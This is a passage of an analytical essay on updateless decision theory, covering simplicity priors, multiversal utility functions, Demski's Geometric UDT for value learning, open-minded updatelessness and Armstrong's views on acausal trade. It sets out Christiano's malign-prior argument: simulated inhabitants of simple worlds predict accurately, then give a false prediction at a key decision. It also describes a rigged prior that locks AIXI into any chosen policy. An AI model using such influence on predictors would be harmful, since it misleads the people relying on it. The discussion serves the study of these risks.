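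In another programming language, describing A's world might take 17 bits, while describing B's still takes 15. B's world would then have four times the weight of A's, so A should give up 1 if B gains more than 1/4, even though the worlds and the agents' goals are the same as before.

### What the choice of language can change

The choice of language has a limited effect on the weights. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is put in front of it. If the translator is *c* bits long, each world's shortest program grows by at most *c* bits. If a translator in the opposite direction is *d* bits long, switching languages can change the ratio between two worlds' weights by a factor of at most 2^(*c* + *d*). In the example the factor was 128, or 2⁷, so the two translators must total at least 7 bits.

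The limit can be very large. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports that it takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes to specify, depending on the language. The gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of more than 10²¹⁶. Müller gives a more extreme case, in which a string records the results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary computer gives that string a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The computer can be modified to print the string when its input is 0, and to run the rest of the input as usual when the first bit is 1. The modified computer can still run every program, but it gives the string a probability above one half.

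The modified computer looks rigged, and Müller tried to define mathematically what makes a computer unnatural. Unnatural computers should be hard for others to imitate, so a random walk from each computer to one that it imitates should seldom visit them. Each computer's long-run share of visits would then be its natural weight. Müller proved that no such shares exist. One reason is that shuffling the names of a computer's outputs produces another computer, which would need the same share as the original. There are infinitely many ways to shuffle, so every share would have to be zero. Müller concluded that any other attempt would face the same ambiguity. A later post, also titled *Stationary algorithmic probability*, reports a draft proof that a broader class of such random walks fails too.

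The choice of language matters less for prediction as evidence accumulates. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on a predictor's errors. They show that agents that have to act have no similar guarantee. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts from a simplicity prior over all computable environments and maximises expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives no reward ever again. While AIXI follows the policy, it can't learn whether departing would really end its rewards.

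For an updateless agent, the factor of 128 between the two languages never shrinks at all.

One possible repair is to allow only languages with short translators to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to choose the reference. Requiring short translators also may not exclude the rigged machine in their construction. If the tiny reward is 0.001, a 10-bit translator is enough to run the reference language on that machine.

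They also prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal across the computable environments, since for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. If each of those environments contained an agent who collected the rewards, Pareto optimality wouldn't rule out any joint policy, and the choice would depend entirely on the weights.

### Caring about gliders everywhere

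A and B cared only about their own worlds. Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) proposes utility functions that cover every mathematical universe. Kosoy represents a universe as an infinite sequence of bits and takes the expected utility under a simplicity prior, as an updateless agent would.

Her example is an agent inside the Game of Life that wants as many gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. To extend this goal to other universes, Kosoy fixes a way of reading any sequence of bits as a history of the grid, including histories that break the rules. The new utility function rewards gliders among cells that obey the rules and penalises cells that don't.

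Suppose someone in our universe runs the Game of Life on a laptop. One program generates a description of our universe, and a second, fairly short program extracts the game's cells from it. Together they form a program whose output contains gliders, so the agent cares about the laptop, but less the longer the extracting program is. In general, the agent cares about whatever a short program can decode into its original concept. Kosoy suggests that human values might work like this, with a concept of people that covers both biological humans and emulations of their brains.

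A commenter worried that random noise could pass for a history of the grid. It could, but a program that finds particular gliders in noise has to contain most of the information about them itself, so it is long and has little weight. A harder objection to answer is that the fixed reading could be chosen so that the agent behaves absurdly, and no evidence would correct it because the reading affects utilities. Kosoy replied that choosing such a reading takes about as much complexity as rigging the universal computer. That is true, but it leaves the agent with two arbitrary choices, the reading and the computer. She also suggested treating only the product of prior and utility as meaningful, so that changing the language changes what the agent wants, much as in Dai's interpretation of the prior as a measure of caring.

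Programs can print part of a universe as well as the whole, so Kosoy's agent cares more about places and times that are easy to specify. Dai saw no strong reason to care more about a distant moment just because its date has a short description. He thought the prior might limit how much a finite being can care about each part of reality without determining how much it should care.

Utility functions like Kosoy's are nosy, which changes the bargain between A and B because the weight of an outcome now depends on where it happens, regardless of which agent wants it. We can return to the first language and give each agent one unit of resources, which yields 1 for its own goal or 3 for the other's. If B spends everything on A's goal, B loses 2⁻¹⁵ and A gains three times that. If A spends a share *x* of its unit on B's goal, A loses 32*x* × 2⁻¹⁵ and B gains 96*x* × 2⁻¹⁵. When both make these trades,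 both gain overall only if *x* is between about 1% and 9.4%.

Under the Nash bargaining solution with equal exponents, B spends everything on A's goal and A spends 5.2% on B's. B does five times as well as it would alone, because even a twentieth of what happens in the simple world matters more to B than everything in its own world. A gains about 4%. If the exponents are proportional to the prior weights, as Harsanyi and Selten proposed for types, A spends only 1.3% on B's goal. A then benefits from the prior twice, through what it has to offer and through its bargaining power.

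### Simple worlds and simple goals

Simple goals can also help an agent because, as Armstrong observed, strangers can work them out more easily and so serve them more easily. But a simple world can contain agents with complicated goals. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few bytes, while the values of anything that evolved there might depend on a long and accidental history.

Suppose A's goal is complicated and B's is simple. C, in a third world, can give either of them one unit of help through a predictor, but the help is wasted unless C guesses that agent's goal correctly. C has narrowed A's goal to 256 equally likely candidates and B's to 4.

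| | Weight of the world | Chance of a correct guess | Value of C's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1/256 | 2⁻¹⁸ |
| B | 2⁻¹⁵ | 1/4 | 2⁻¹⁷ |

C should help B, although A's world has 32 times the weight of B's. Helping A would be better only if C could narrow A's goal to fewer than 128 candidates.

Agents in other worlds can easily guess some goals but can't help achieve them. For example, an agent might want the largest possible network in which every node knows the name of every other. Agents in another world can't add to this network, because nodes there can't learn the names of the nodes in this one.

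### When the sum has no value

All these calculations assume that each expected utility is a definite number, but de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that it may not be under a prior of this kind. Every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined if the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound, and if the utility function has no upper limit and a program can find experiences worth more than any given number.

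The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities can grow:

1. Take a program that prints a large number. A fixed amount of extra code turns it into an environment that provides at least that much utility.
2. The probability of such an environment shrinks at a rate with a computable limit, roughly halving with each added bit.
3. The largest number that programs up to a given length can print repeatedly overtakes every computable function, including the one that limits how fast the probabilities shrink.
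4. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the total never settles on a finite number.

More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these environments fit whatever the agent has seen. De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. Kosoy's utility functions are defined over whole universes, and she says the same problem arises for them.

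One agent whose expected utility is infinite under every policy is enough to ruin a compromise. If A is such an agent and B's expected utility is finite, any weighted sum that gives A a positive weight is infinite under every policy, so it can't rank one policy above another, even where only B's interests are at stake.

Kosoy's solution is to require bounded utility functions. If a utility function stays between 0 and 1, so does its expected value, since the prior weights add up to at most 1. The drawback is that once gains are large enough, further gains add little utility. Suppose a life of *T* years is worth 1 − e^(−*T*/100). A thousand years is worth 0.99995, so the agent would turn down a 99.99% chance of a million years to keep a certain thousand. A commenter doubted that human preferences are bounded if people could live forever. Kosoy suggested adding a finite bonus for living forever,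 so that an infinite life is worth 2 and any finite life less than 1. An agent with those preferences would give up any finite life for an even chance of living forever.

Bounds also limit what agents in complicated worlds can ask for. If both utility functions in the first example run from 0 to 1, B can gain at most 1, which counts as much as 1/32 of a unit for A. Maximizing the equally weighted sum would therefore never require A to give up more than about 3% of its range for B, however much B needed the help.

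### Influence from simple worlds

Agents in simple worlds might try to exploit their weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out Paul Christiano's argument about how they could influence someone who makes predictions with a simplicity prior and acts on them. A short description of that person's observations might involve simulating a simple world whose inhabitants evolved, worked out that others use such priors, and began to simulate them. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a long history carries no penalty. The inhabitants could give accurate predictions until the person faced an important decision, then give whichever prediction led to the result they wanted.

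Xu guesses that a world with such inhabitants takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe, while the observations surrounding an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes. These rough guesses suggest that describing the simple world would be a small part of the total.

One objection is that simple worlds with different goals would cancel one another out. Xu replies that the simplest world might dominate, or that the worlds could compromise. If a hundred worlds have equal influence, each can try to use its influence with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains. This resembles the coin toss between the paperclip and staple AIs, except that the worlds would have to settle on the compromise without contact.

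In the later post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic accepts that the argument isn't obviously flawed but notes that it requires a lot. The simple world has to produce intelligent life fairly early, its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes, and they need enough computing power for the simulations. The former sceptic guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no program can calculate the full prior, so nobody inside a computable world could use it exactly or simulate someone who did. That weakens the argument as stated, though people who used an approximation might still be vulnerable.

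A commenter on the former sceptic's post thought the person could refuse to be influenced, since simulators would have no reason to interfere with someone who never gives in. Another replied that the person needs beliefs about the situation before choosing a response, and that those beliefs come from the same prior.

An updateless agent can be influenced even if nobody simulates it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a Lizard World that works like No-mega in the counterfactual mugging, since its inhabitants reward agents whose policies follow ordinary updating. The post gives that world a prior probability of one half, but its influence could be much greater under a simplicity prior. If Lizard World takes 10 bits to specify and Earth takes 15, the lizards need to offer only about $155 to outweigh the $4,950 that paying Omega is worth on Earth, so an updateless agent on Earth would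 refuse to pay.

A participant in the discussion feared that a broad prior would make updateless agents obey "imaginary Gods". Another replied that ordinary Bayesians can have strange priors too, such as a belief that God will reward them after death for not eating apples, and asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems. A reasonable prior might, but a short description doesn't make a prior reasonable, since Lizard World is simpler than Earth in some language. The agent that refuses to pay is also getting a good offer from the lizards, judged by its own prior, and has no more reason to turn them down than A has to turn down B.

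## One agent unsure whether it values puppies or rainbows

The parties to a compromise can also be different sets of values, when a single agent doesn't yet know which set it should serve. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) considers an AI whose builders want it to serve human values but can't write those values down, so it has to learn them by observing people. Researchers call this value learning. It looks impossible for an AI that follows UDT, because learning seems to require updating on evidence.

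In Demski's example, humans value either rainbows or puppies, each with a prior probability of one half. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to humans who value rainbows, while a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 to humans who value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Neither group values what the other wants. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI can tell whether it is in the rainbow world, where humans value rainbows, or the puppy world.

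| What the AI makes | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| What humans want in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to make whatever the humans in each world want, and this doesn't depend on the exact prior. If the rainbow world has prior probability *r*, the policy's expected utility is 100*r* + 90(1 − *r*), and every other policy lacks at least one of those two terms. The AI never updates its prior, but its actions still depend on what it learns, as with Dai's agent and the urn of red and white balls.

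### When the values are nosy

In Demski's second version, both possible sets of values are nosy. Humans who value rainbows want them in the puppy world as much as in their own, and humans who value puppies also want them in the rainbow world. Demski credits Diffractor with discovering the problem this causes.

| What the AI makes | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected utility |
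|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| What humans want in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now fills the universe with rainbows in every world, even in the puppy world, where the AI learns within three seconds that humans want puppies.

Demski argues that things in the puppy world can depend on what happens in the rainbow world, even though only one of them is real, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Even without a simulation, mathematics contains a description of both worlds if mathematical statements are true or false. A utility function that counts puppies in such descriptions is nosy, like Kosoy's functions that count gliders in every mathematical universe.

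An AI can also have reason to act as if its values were nosy when they aren't. Suppose Omega is in the puppy world, simulates the rainbow world, and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what the AI does in the simulation. An AI that cares only about puppies in its own world then has to consider what it would do in the rainbow world.

The builders could avoid the problem by giving nosy values a prior probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. Many people would object to torture in another universe even if its inhabitants approved of it. Demski suggested calling values that aren't nosy "nice neighbours", but a commenter pointed out that such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

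### A small change in the prior

With nosy values, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200*r* and making puppies everywhere is worth 180(1 − *r*). The two are equal when *r* is 9/19, or about 0.474. The AI makes only rainbows if *r* is higher than that and only puppies if it is lower. Raising the prior from 0.47 to 0.48 therefore switches the AI from puppies to rainbows in both worlds. At 0.47, puppies score 95.4 and rainbows 94, while at 0.48, puppies score 93.6 and rainbows 96.

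Making what humans want in each world is never strictly the best policy, because its score is always halfway between the scores for rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere. It ties for best only at 9/19, where all four policies score about 94.7.

If the values are less nosy, what the AI learns can still affect what it makes. Suppose humans value what they want at a fraction *n* of its usual value when it is made in the other world instead of their own. In the puppy world, the AI then compares 90(1 − *r*) from puppies with 100*nr* from rainbows. In the rainbow world, it compares 100*r* from rainbows with 90*n*(1 − *r*) from puppies. In each world, it makes what the humans there want if *r*/(1 − *r*) is between 0.9*n* and 0.9/*n*.

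| Value of the other world, *n* | Priors for which the AI acts on what it learns |
|---|---|
| 0 | All between 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 1 | Only 0.474, as one of four tied policies |

With even odds, the AI therefore ignores what humans want only if *n* is above 0.9. The threshold is this high only because rainbows and puppies are almost equally easy to make. If a universe of puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, the AI would make rainbows in the puppy world whenever *n* was above 0.1.

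Adding more possible values makes the result more lopsided. Suppose there are ten equally likely sets of values, all fully nosy, and in each world the AI can score 100 by serving one particular set or 90 by serving any of the others. Serving the easiest set in all ten worlds scores 100 on average, while serving the values that humans have in each world scores 91. UDT would therefore have the AI serve the easiest set everywhere, despite a 90% chance that humans have different values.

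### Bargaining between possible values

Demski proposes that the AI treat its hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. Nobody actually negotiates. The AI calculates what a fair deal would be, in four steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses about what humans value.
2. Work out what an agent that updates would do, and how good that policy is under each hypothesis. This is the disagreement point.
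3. For every other policy, calculate how much better or worse it is under each hypothesis than the disagreement point.
4. Among the policies that are no worse under any hypothesis, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

The last two steps are the Nash bargaining solution, which Demski chose mostly out of habit. The restriction in the fourth step is necessary because, as a commenter noted, the product of two losses is positive. If the AI made nothing in the second version, the "gains" would be −100 and −90, with a product of 9,000.

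Geometric UDT is named after the geometric mean. The geometric mean of two gains is the square root of their product, so the same policy maximises both, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains. Demski took the word "geometric" from Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, but says the connection is weak because an agent following Geometric UDT still maximises expected utility under some prior.

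In the puppies and rainbows case, an updating agent makes what humans want in each world, so the disagreement point is 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. No policy improves on both numbers, because any share of a world that goes to rainbows can't go to puppies. The largest product of the two gains is therefore zero, and the AI stays at the disagreement point, still making what humans want in each world.

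The product alone wouldn't ensure this. Making the opposite of what humans want in each world also scores 100 and 90, so its product is also zero. The AI avoids that policy only because it stays at the disagreement point when there is nothing to gain.

Since the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, it maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and calls the AI's actual initial beliefs the honest prior. The honest prior gives the rainbow world a probability of 1/2, while the fair prior gives it 9/19. Under the fair prior, a world of rainbows is worth 100 × 9/19 and a world of puppies is worth 90 × 10/19, which are both about 47.4. All four policies therefore maximise expected utility under the fair prior, so it doesn't determine which one to choose. The same is true of the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the paperclip and staple AIs.

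The honest prior doesn't affect the outcome as long as it gives both worlds some weight, because the AI soon learns from the evidence which world it is in. If the evidence were weaker, the result would depend on how the updating agent makes decisions. Suppose that after its observations, the agent gives the rainbow hypothesis a 60% probability. If it maximises expected utility, it makes only rainbows. Demski would also allow Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and acts as if it were true. The agent then has a 40% chance of making puppies, and this is the starting point for bargaining.

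### A swap that helps both

Utility can rise under both hypotheses if the worlds suit different goals. Suppose rainbows are much easier to make in the puppy world, so filling it with them is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis. The other numbers stay the same, and both sets of values are still fully nosy.

The AI should now fill the rainbow world with puppies and use some share *b* of the puppy world for rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis gains 200*b* − 100 over the disagreement point, and the puppy hypothesis gains 90(1 − *b*). The product of these gains is highest when *b* is 3/4.

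| Policy | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected utility by the honest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans want in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| The opposite in each world | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Geometric UDT | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 |

Ordinary UDT would make rainbows everywhere, which is best by the honest prior but worthless if humans want puppies. Under Geometric UDT, humans do better than they would with an updating AI, whether they want puppies or rainbows. The fair prior is now 9/29, or about 0.31. At that probability, rainbows and puppies are equally valuable in the puppy world, so the AI is willing to divide that world between them.

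Demski also suggests adjusting for the probability of each hypothesis. The probabilities would have to be exponents, as in Harsanyi and Selten's rule. In this example, rainbows then get (1 + *r*)/2 of the puppy world. If *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, their share rises from 75% to 90%, and the puppy hypothesis still gets 99. By contrast, ordinary UDT switches abruptly from puppies everywhere to the full swap at *r* = 0.31, and then to rainbows everywhere at *r* = 0.474.

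*Respecting your Local Preferences*, from Garrabrant's series, gives a similar example in which one side of a person wants to save the world and has an exponent of 2/3, while the other wants to play video games and has an exponent of 1/3. There are five kinds of world, and work in world *i* is *i* times as effective as in world 1. The largest product comes from working all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and playing all the time in worlds 1 and 2. Both sides get 20% more this way than if they bargained separately in each world, which would lead the person to work two thirds of the time in all five.

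For the AI, such a swap depends heavily on the values really being nosy. Humans who want rainbows would live in a world that contains only puppies, and would have to be satisfied with rainbows in a world that doesn't exist. If they care only about their own world, they get nothing. The AI could guard against this by adding a third hypothesis, that humans want rainbows but aren't nosy. If it can't tell the two kinds of rainbow lover apart, it can't give any part of the rainbow world to puppies without making the outcome worse under the new hypothesis. Replacing puppies with rainbows in the puppy world then brings no gain under the puppy hypothesis, so there is no swap.

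### Whether rainbows everywhere is a mistake

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the original AI was right to make only rainbows. If neither set of values depends on which world the AI is in, there is no point in finding out which world that is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that it depends on what the even odds represent. Making only rainbows is correct if the odds are the best description of what people prefer, but if they express uncertainty about true values that people have but can't yet describe, the AI should serve those true values. The commenter answered that assuming nosiness removes the difference, because people who are unsure of their values but want them served everywhere should still choose the option that takes fewer resources.

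Demski compared his argument to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is. He argued that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, even without knowing what those values are. This is true compared with an updating AI, at least in the sense that Geometric UDT is never worse, but not compared with ordinary UDT. If humans want rainbows, rainbows everywhere are worth 200 to them, and Geometric UDT gives them 100.

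Geometric UDT is more like insurance. It lowers expected utility under the honest prior from 100 to 95, and it prevents the outcome where humans get nothing. Someone who accepts the honest prior and the utilities has no reason to make this trade, because the utilities already include how bad that outcome is. The commenter therefore seems right about the example as stated. Demski's argument is stronger if people don't trust the prior enough to rely on it completely.

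He mentions Knightian uncertainty, which people can't express as probabilities, as another possible justification. An agent that judged policies only by their worst case would give about 0.95 of a world to rainbows and 1.05 worlds to puppies, so that humans got 94.7 either way. This is close to one world each, but unlike the Nash solution, it requires comparing the units of the two utility functions.

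Another commenter proposed making the AI care only that its own actions fit the values it observes. The builders meant the AI to do what the humans around it want, but in the nosy version it maximises some pattern in every world. The change would restore the first version of the problem and make learning worthwhile. But if human values are nosy, such an AI would leave out part of what humans care about. Demski raises the same objection to ruling out nosy values in the prior.

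An AI with an honest prior of 1/2 would expect to gain 5 by rewriting itself to follow ordinary UDT. Under the fair prior it would have no such reason to rewrite itself, so to keep following Geometric UDT it would have to adopt that prior permanently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT keep their properties over time. Any such result for Geometric UDT would have to specify which of the two priors the AI uses when it considers changing itself.

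### Opposite values

Bargaining fails if the prior includes two hypotheses with exactly opposite utility functions. Suppose there is a small chance that humans love statues and a small chance that they hate them just as much. Any policy that is better under one of these hypotheses is worse under the other, so both gains are zero under every acceptable policy. The product of all the gains is then zero for every such policy, including the swap between puppies and rainbows. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the swap to the disagreement point, even though the swap has nothing to do with statues.

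A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair is enough to make the rule fail, and Demski confirmed that it is. He thought the rule could probably be improved. One obvious change would be to leave out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain, while still requiring that it not lose. The AI could then make the swap and leave the statues alone.

That doesn't help if every hypothesis has an opposite. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, where the set of possible utility functions may be broad enough to include the negative of each one. The swap would then be worse under the hypotheses that humans hate rainbows or hate puppies, so the AI would do whatever an updating agent does. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which the designers would choose so that it very probably includes human values. The result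 would depend heavily on their choice, because a coalition that includes the hypothesis that humans love puppies would allow the swap only if it left out the hypothesis that humans hate them.

Milder conflicts may be easier to resolve. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that when agents refine their values, zero-sum games typically become positive-sum, and the agents can all gain more from Nash bargaining. For example, if rainbow lovers decided on reflection that they cared only about the sky, and puppy lovers that they cared only about the ground, both could have everything they wanted in both worlds. The agents in the paper refine their own values, whereas an AI would have to work out how people with each possible set of values would refine theirs.

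### How to divide the prior

The product also depends on how the AI divides its prior into hypotheses, just as it did when we split Bob into a red-haired and a brown-haired type. If the AI splits the puppy hypothesis in two based on an irrelevant detail and doesn't use exponents, the share of the puppy world that goes to rainbows in the swap falls from 3/4 to 2/3. With exponents, the split makes no difference.

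A commenter worried that exponents would favour improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result. This isn't a problem for choosing a policy, because measuring the gains in smaller units would make them all larger than 1 and multiply every policy's score by the same number.

Exponents also lead to proportional division in simple cases. If the disagreement point gave both hypotheses nothing, and they had to share a fixed amount, each would get a share equal to its probability. Philosophers have looked for a similar result for people who are unsure what is morally right. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between two moral theories. The paper presents a bargaining approach that respects the intuition that she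 should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory.

Exponents don't determine which differences should separate one hypothesis from another. If the AI treats its whole prior as one hypothesis, it has only one gain to maximise, so under Geometric UDT it makes rainbows everywhere, just as it does under ordinary UDT.

The counterfactual mugging shows the same problem. An updating agent refuses to pay on tails, so refusal is the disagreement point. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying costs the tails hypothesis $100, and a Geometric UDT agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying gains it $4,950 on average, and the agent pays. In the symmetric version of the mugging, the agent pays either way, because both hypotheses gain. The AI therefore needs to know which uncertainties to bargain over and which to average over, and Demski's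 proposal has no rule for this.

### Possibilities that nobody had considered

Demski presents Geometric UDT as an explicit model of some ideas from an earlier proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin (2023). The proposal concerns agents that fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from thinking it improbable. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worried that early AIs might rush to commit to a policy, to get ahead of other AIs, and later discover something that would have changed their minds.

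A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery of a new possibility and keeps to its policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. The agent replaces its prior because the old one was incomplete, but this differs from updating because it still chooses its policy from the starting point.

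Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent that moves first but can predict her policy. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice will dare whatever happens. A "crazy" opponent always dares.

| Alice's policy | Her payoff against a normal opponent | Her payoff against a crazy opponent |
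|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 |

If Alice knows about both kinds of opponent, she should always dare if the prior probability of a crazy one is below 1/10. If she has never thought of crazy opponents, she plans always to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. When it dares instead, she realises that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice still dares, and crashes if the opponent is crazy. An open-minded Alice who decides that she should have given crazy opponents a prior probability of 1/2 compares −5 for daring with −1 for swerving, and swerves. If she decides on 5%, she compares −0.5 with −1 and dares, even though an updating agent in her position would swerve.

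A normal opponent can exploit an open-minded Alice. If it predicts that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy opponents, it can dare in order to make her think of them, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised prior, which seems right in this case, since by refusing to be exploited Alice would get 1 more against a normal opponent but 9 less against a crazy one.

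In a comment on the forum version of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Dagon objected that being able to revoke a commitment always makes it less valuable. The reply was that an open-minded agent doesn't give up expected value in the relevant sense. That is correct under the revised prior, but under the old one, Alice does lose expected value by swerving. The disagreement is again about which prior should be used to evaluate the policy.

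Macé and colleagues left open how an agent should choose its revised prior, and whether it should be open-minded about its values too. Demski's fair prior offers an answer to both. He treats uncertainty about values as a kind of uncertainty about the correct prior, since a world can include facts about which values are correct. When a commenter asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he replied that preferences always involve both probabilities and utilities, and that UDT further blurs the line between them, much as Dai's reading of the prior does.

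However, Geometric UDT can bargain only between hypotheses already in the prior. An AI that has never considered puppies gives them nothing. If it thinks of them later, it could add the new hypothesis and repeat the calculation. But it would still need a reason to reconsider its policy, which open-mindedness supplies.

The two proposals can also differ when Alice knows about both kinds of opponent. An updating Alice swerves when her opponent dares, so the disagreement point is −1 under both hypotheses. Always daring would gain her 1 if the opponent is normal but lose her 9 if it is crazy. If the two kinds of opponent are separate hypotheses, under Geometric UDT she swerves even if only one opponent in a million is crazy, whereas under Macé and colleagues' proposal she dares unless the probability of a crazy opponent is above 1/10.

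LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists no proposal later than Geometric UDT. Demski says Geometric UDT addresses the problems he raised in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the 2024 essay that described Lizard World, but it does so only in part. With Geometric UDT, an agent on Earth never does worse than one that updates, however much the lizards offer. But the lizards reward agents for behaving as if they update, so the lizards already get what they want at the disagreement point. If the agent paid Omega, it would lose its reward in Lizard World and gain nothing there, so the agent on Earth still refuses to pay.

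## An agent asked to serve values it might have had

Geometric UDT lets an AI bargain between values humans may really have. An updateless agent might also have a reason to serve values it knows it doesn't have, if its prior includes worlds where it would have had them. Lukas Gloor's post for CLR introduces the idea with two brothers who have to share a pizza.

Suppose the hungrier brother values the whole pizza at 10, the other values it at 4, and each values half of it half as much. Beforehand, each brother is equally likely to be the hungrier one.

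| Plan | Value to the hungrier brother | Value to the other | What each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Whole pizza to the hungrier | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both brothers would have agreed in advance to give the whole pizza to the hungrier one. Once they know who that is, the other brother loses 2 by following this plan. Gloor describes updatelessness as acting as if they had made the agreement, because they once could have made it and both would have expected to gain. He also mentions a stronger and more contested kind of updatelessness that doesn't depend on any past chance to commit.

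### Insurance that comes too late

Armstrong removes that chance in a post from his series *Acausal trade*. Omega tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born as someone else, with radically different and stupid values. The question is whether you have any reason to serve those values.

Suppose you care about music, while the person you might have been would have cared only about collecting bottle caps. Each of you can produce 3 units of what the other wants by giving up 1 unit of what you want yourself, and each would do so only if the other would have done the same. If each of you had a prior probability of one half of being born, the deal has an expected gain of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 by each set of values. An updateless agent that cares about music even in worlds where it was never born would therefore collect bottle caps.

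Armstrong thinks you have no reason to do so. His argument has four steps:

1. Agents have a reason to adopt a theory like UDT because committing early is profitable.
2. An agent can't commit to anything before it exists.
3. From the first moment of its existence, it has its own values and not the others, so the deal costs it 1 and brings it nothing.
4. The deal is therefore never profitable for an agent that exists.

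As he puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late."

The model for the first step is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes. If it learns about such games early enough, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box, because that earns it the million whenever the predictor examines it after the change. But if the predictor examined it before the change, it will still take both boxes, since it sees no gain in doing otherwise. When the prediction is made before the agent exists, the agent can never rewrite itself in time.

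If someone had simulated both possible people before the birth, the simulations could have negotiated, and both would have gained by agreeing. But whichever of them was born would lose by keeping the agreement. Armstrong adds that an agent that refuses the deal would never want to change its mind, because it would gain nothing by changing. He thinks that even if some abstract principle required ideal agents to accept, humans are not ideal agents, so neither they nor the AIs they build have to.

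He allows three exceptions, each of which restores the profit:

- You might be a simulation. If somebody in the bottle-cap world is running you to find out whether you would agree, agreeing brings about 3 units of music there. It is worthwhile if the probability that you are the simulation is above 1/4.
- Other agents might enforce the deal. If a large network of them punishes anyone who refuses, you should agree when you expect the punishment to cost you more than 1 unit.
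- The world with the bottle-cap collector might be real. If it is as real as yours, and you value music there at a fraction *d* of its value here, the deal is worth 3*d* − 1 to you, which is positive when *d* is above 1/3. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, no different from a deal with a distant part of our own universe.

### Profit or the prior

Someone who thinks the right policy is the one that is best by the prior has to reject Armstrong's first step. On this view, UDT doesn't need the gains from early commitment to justify it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent ever had a chance to commit. The agent should pay in the counterfactual mugging even if it first heard of the game when Omega asked for the money.

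Armstrong denies this. He accepts that if an agent first thinks about the mugging when it learns that the coin came up tails, it has been lucky and should keep its $100. On this view, two agents with the same goals and the same information about the coin should act differently because one happened to think about such games a day earlier. That is a little odd, though perhaps no odder than someone who signed a contract yesterday having a reason to pay today that other people lack.

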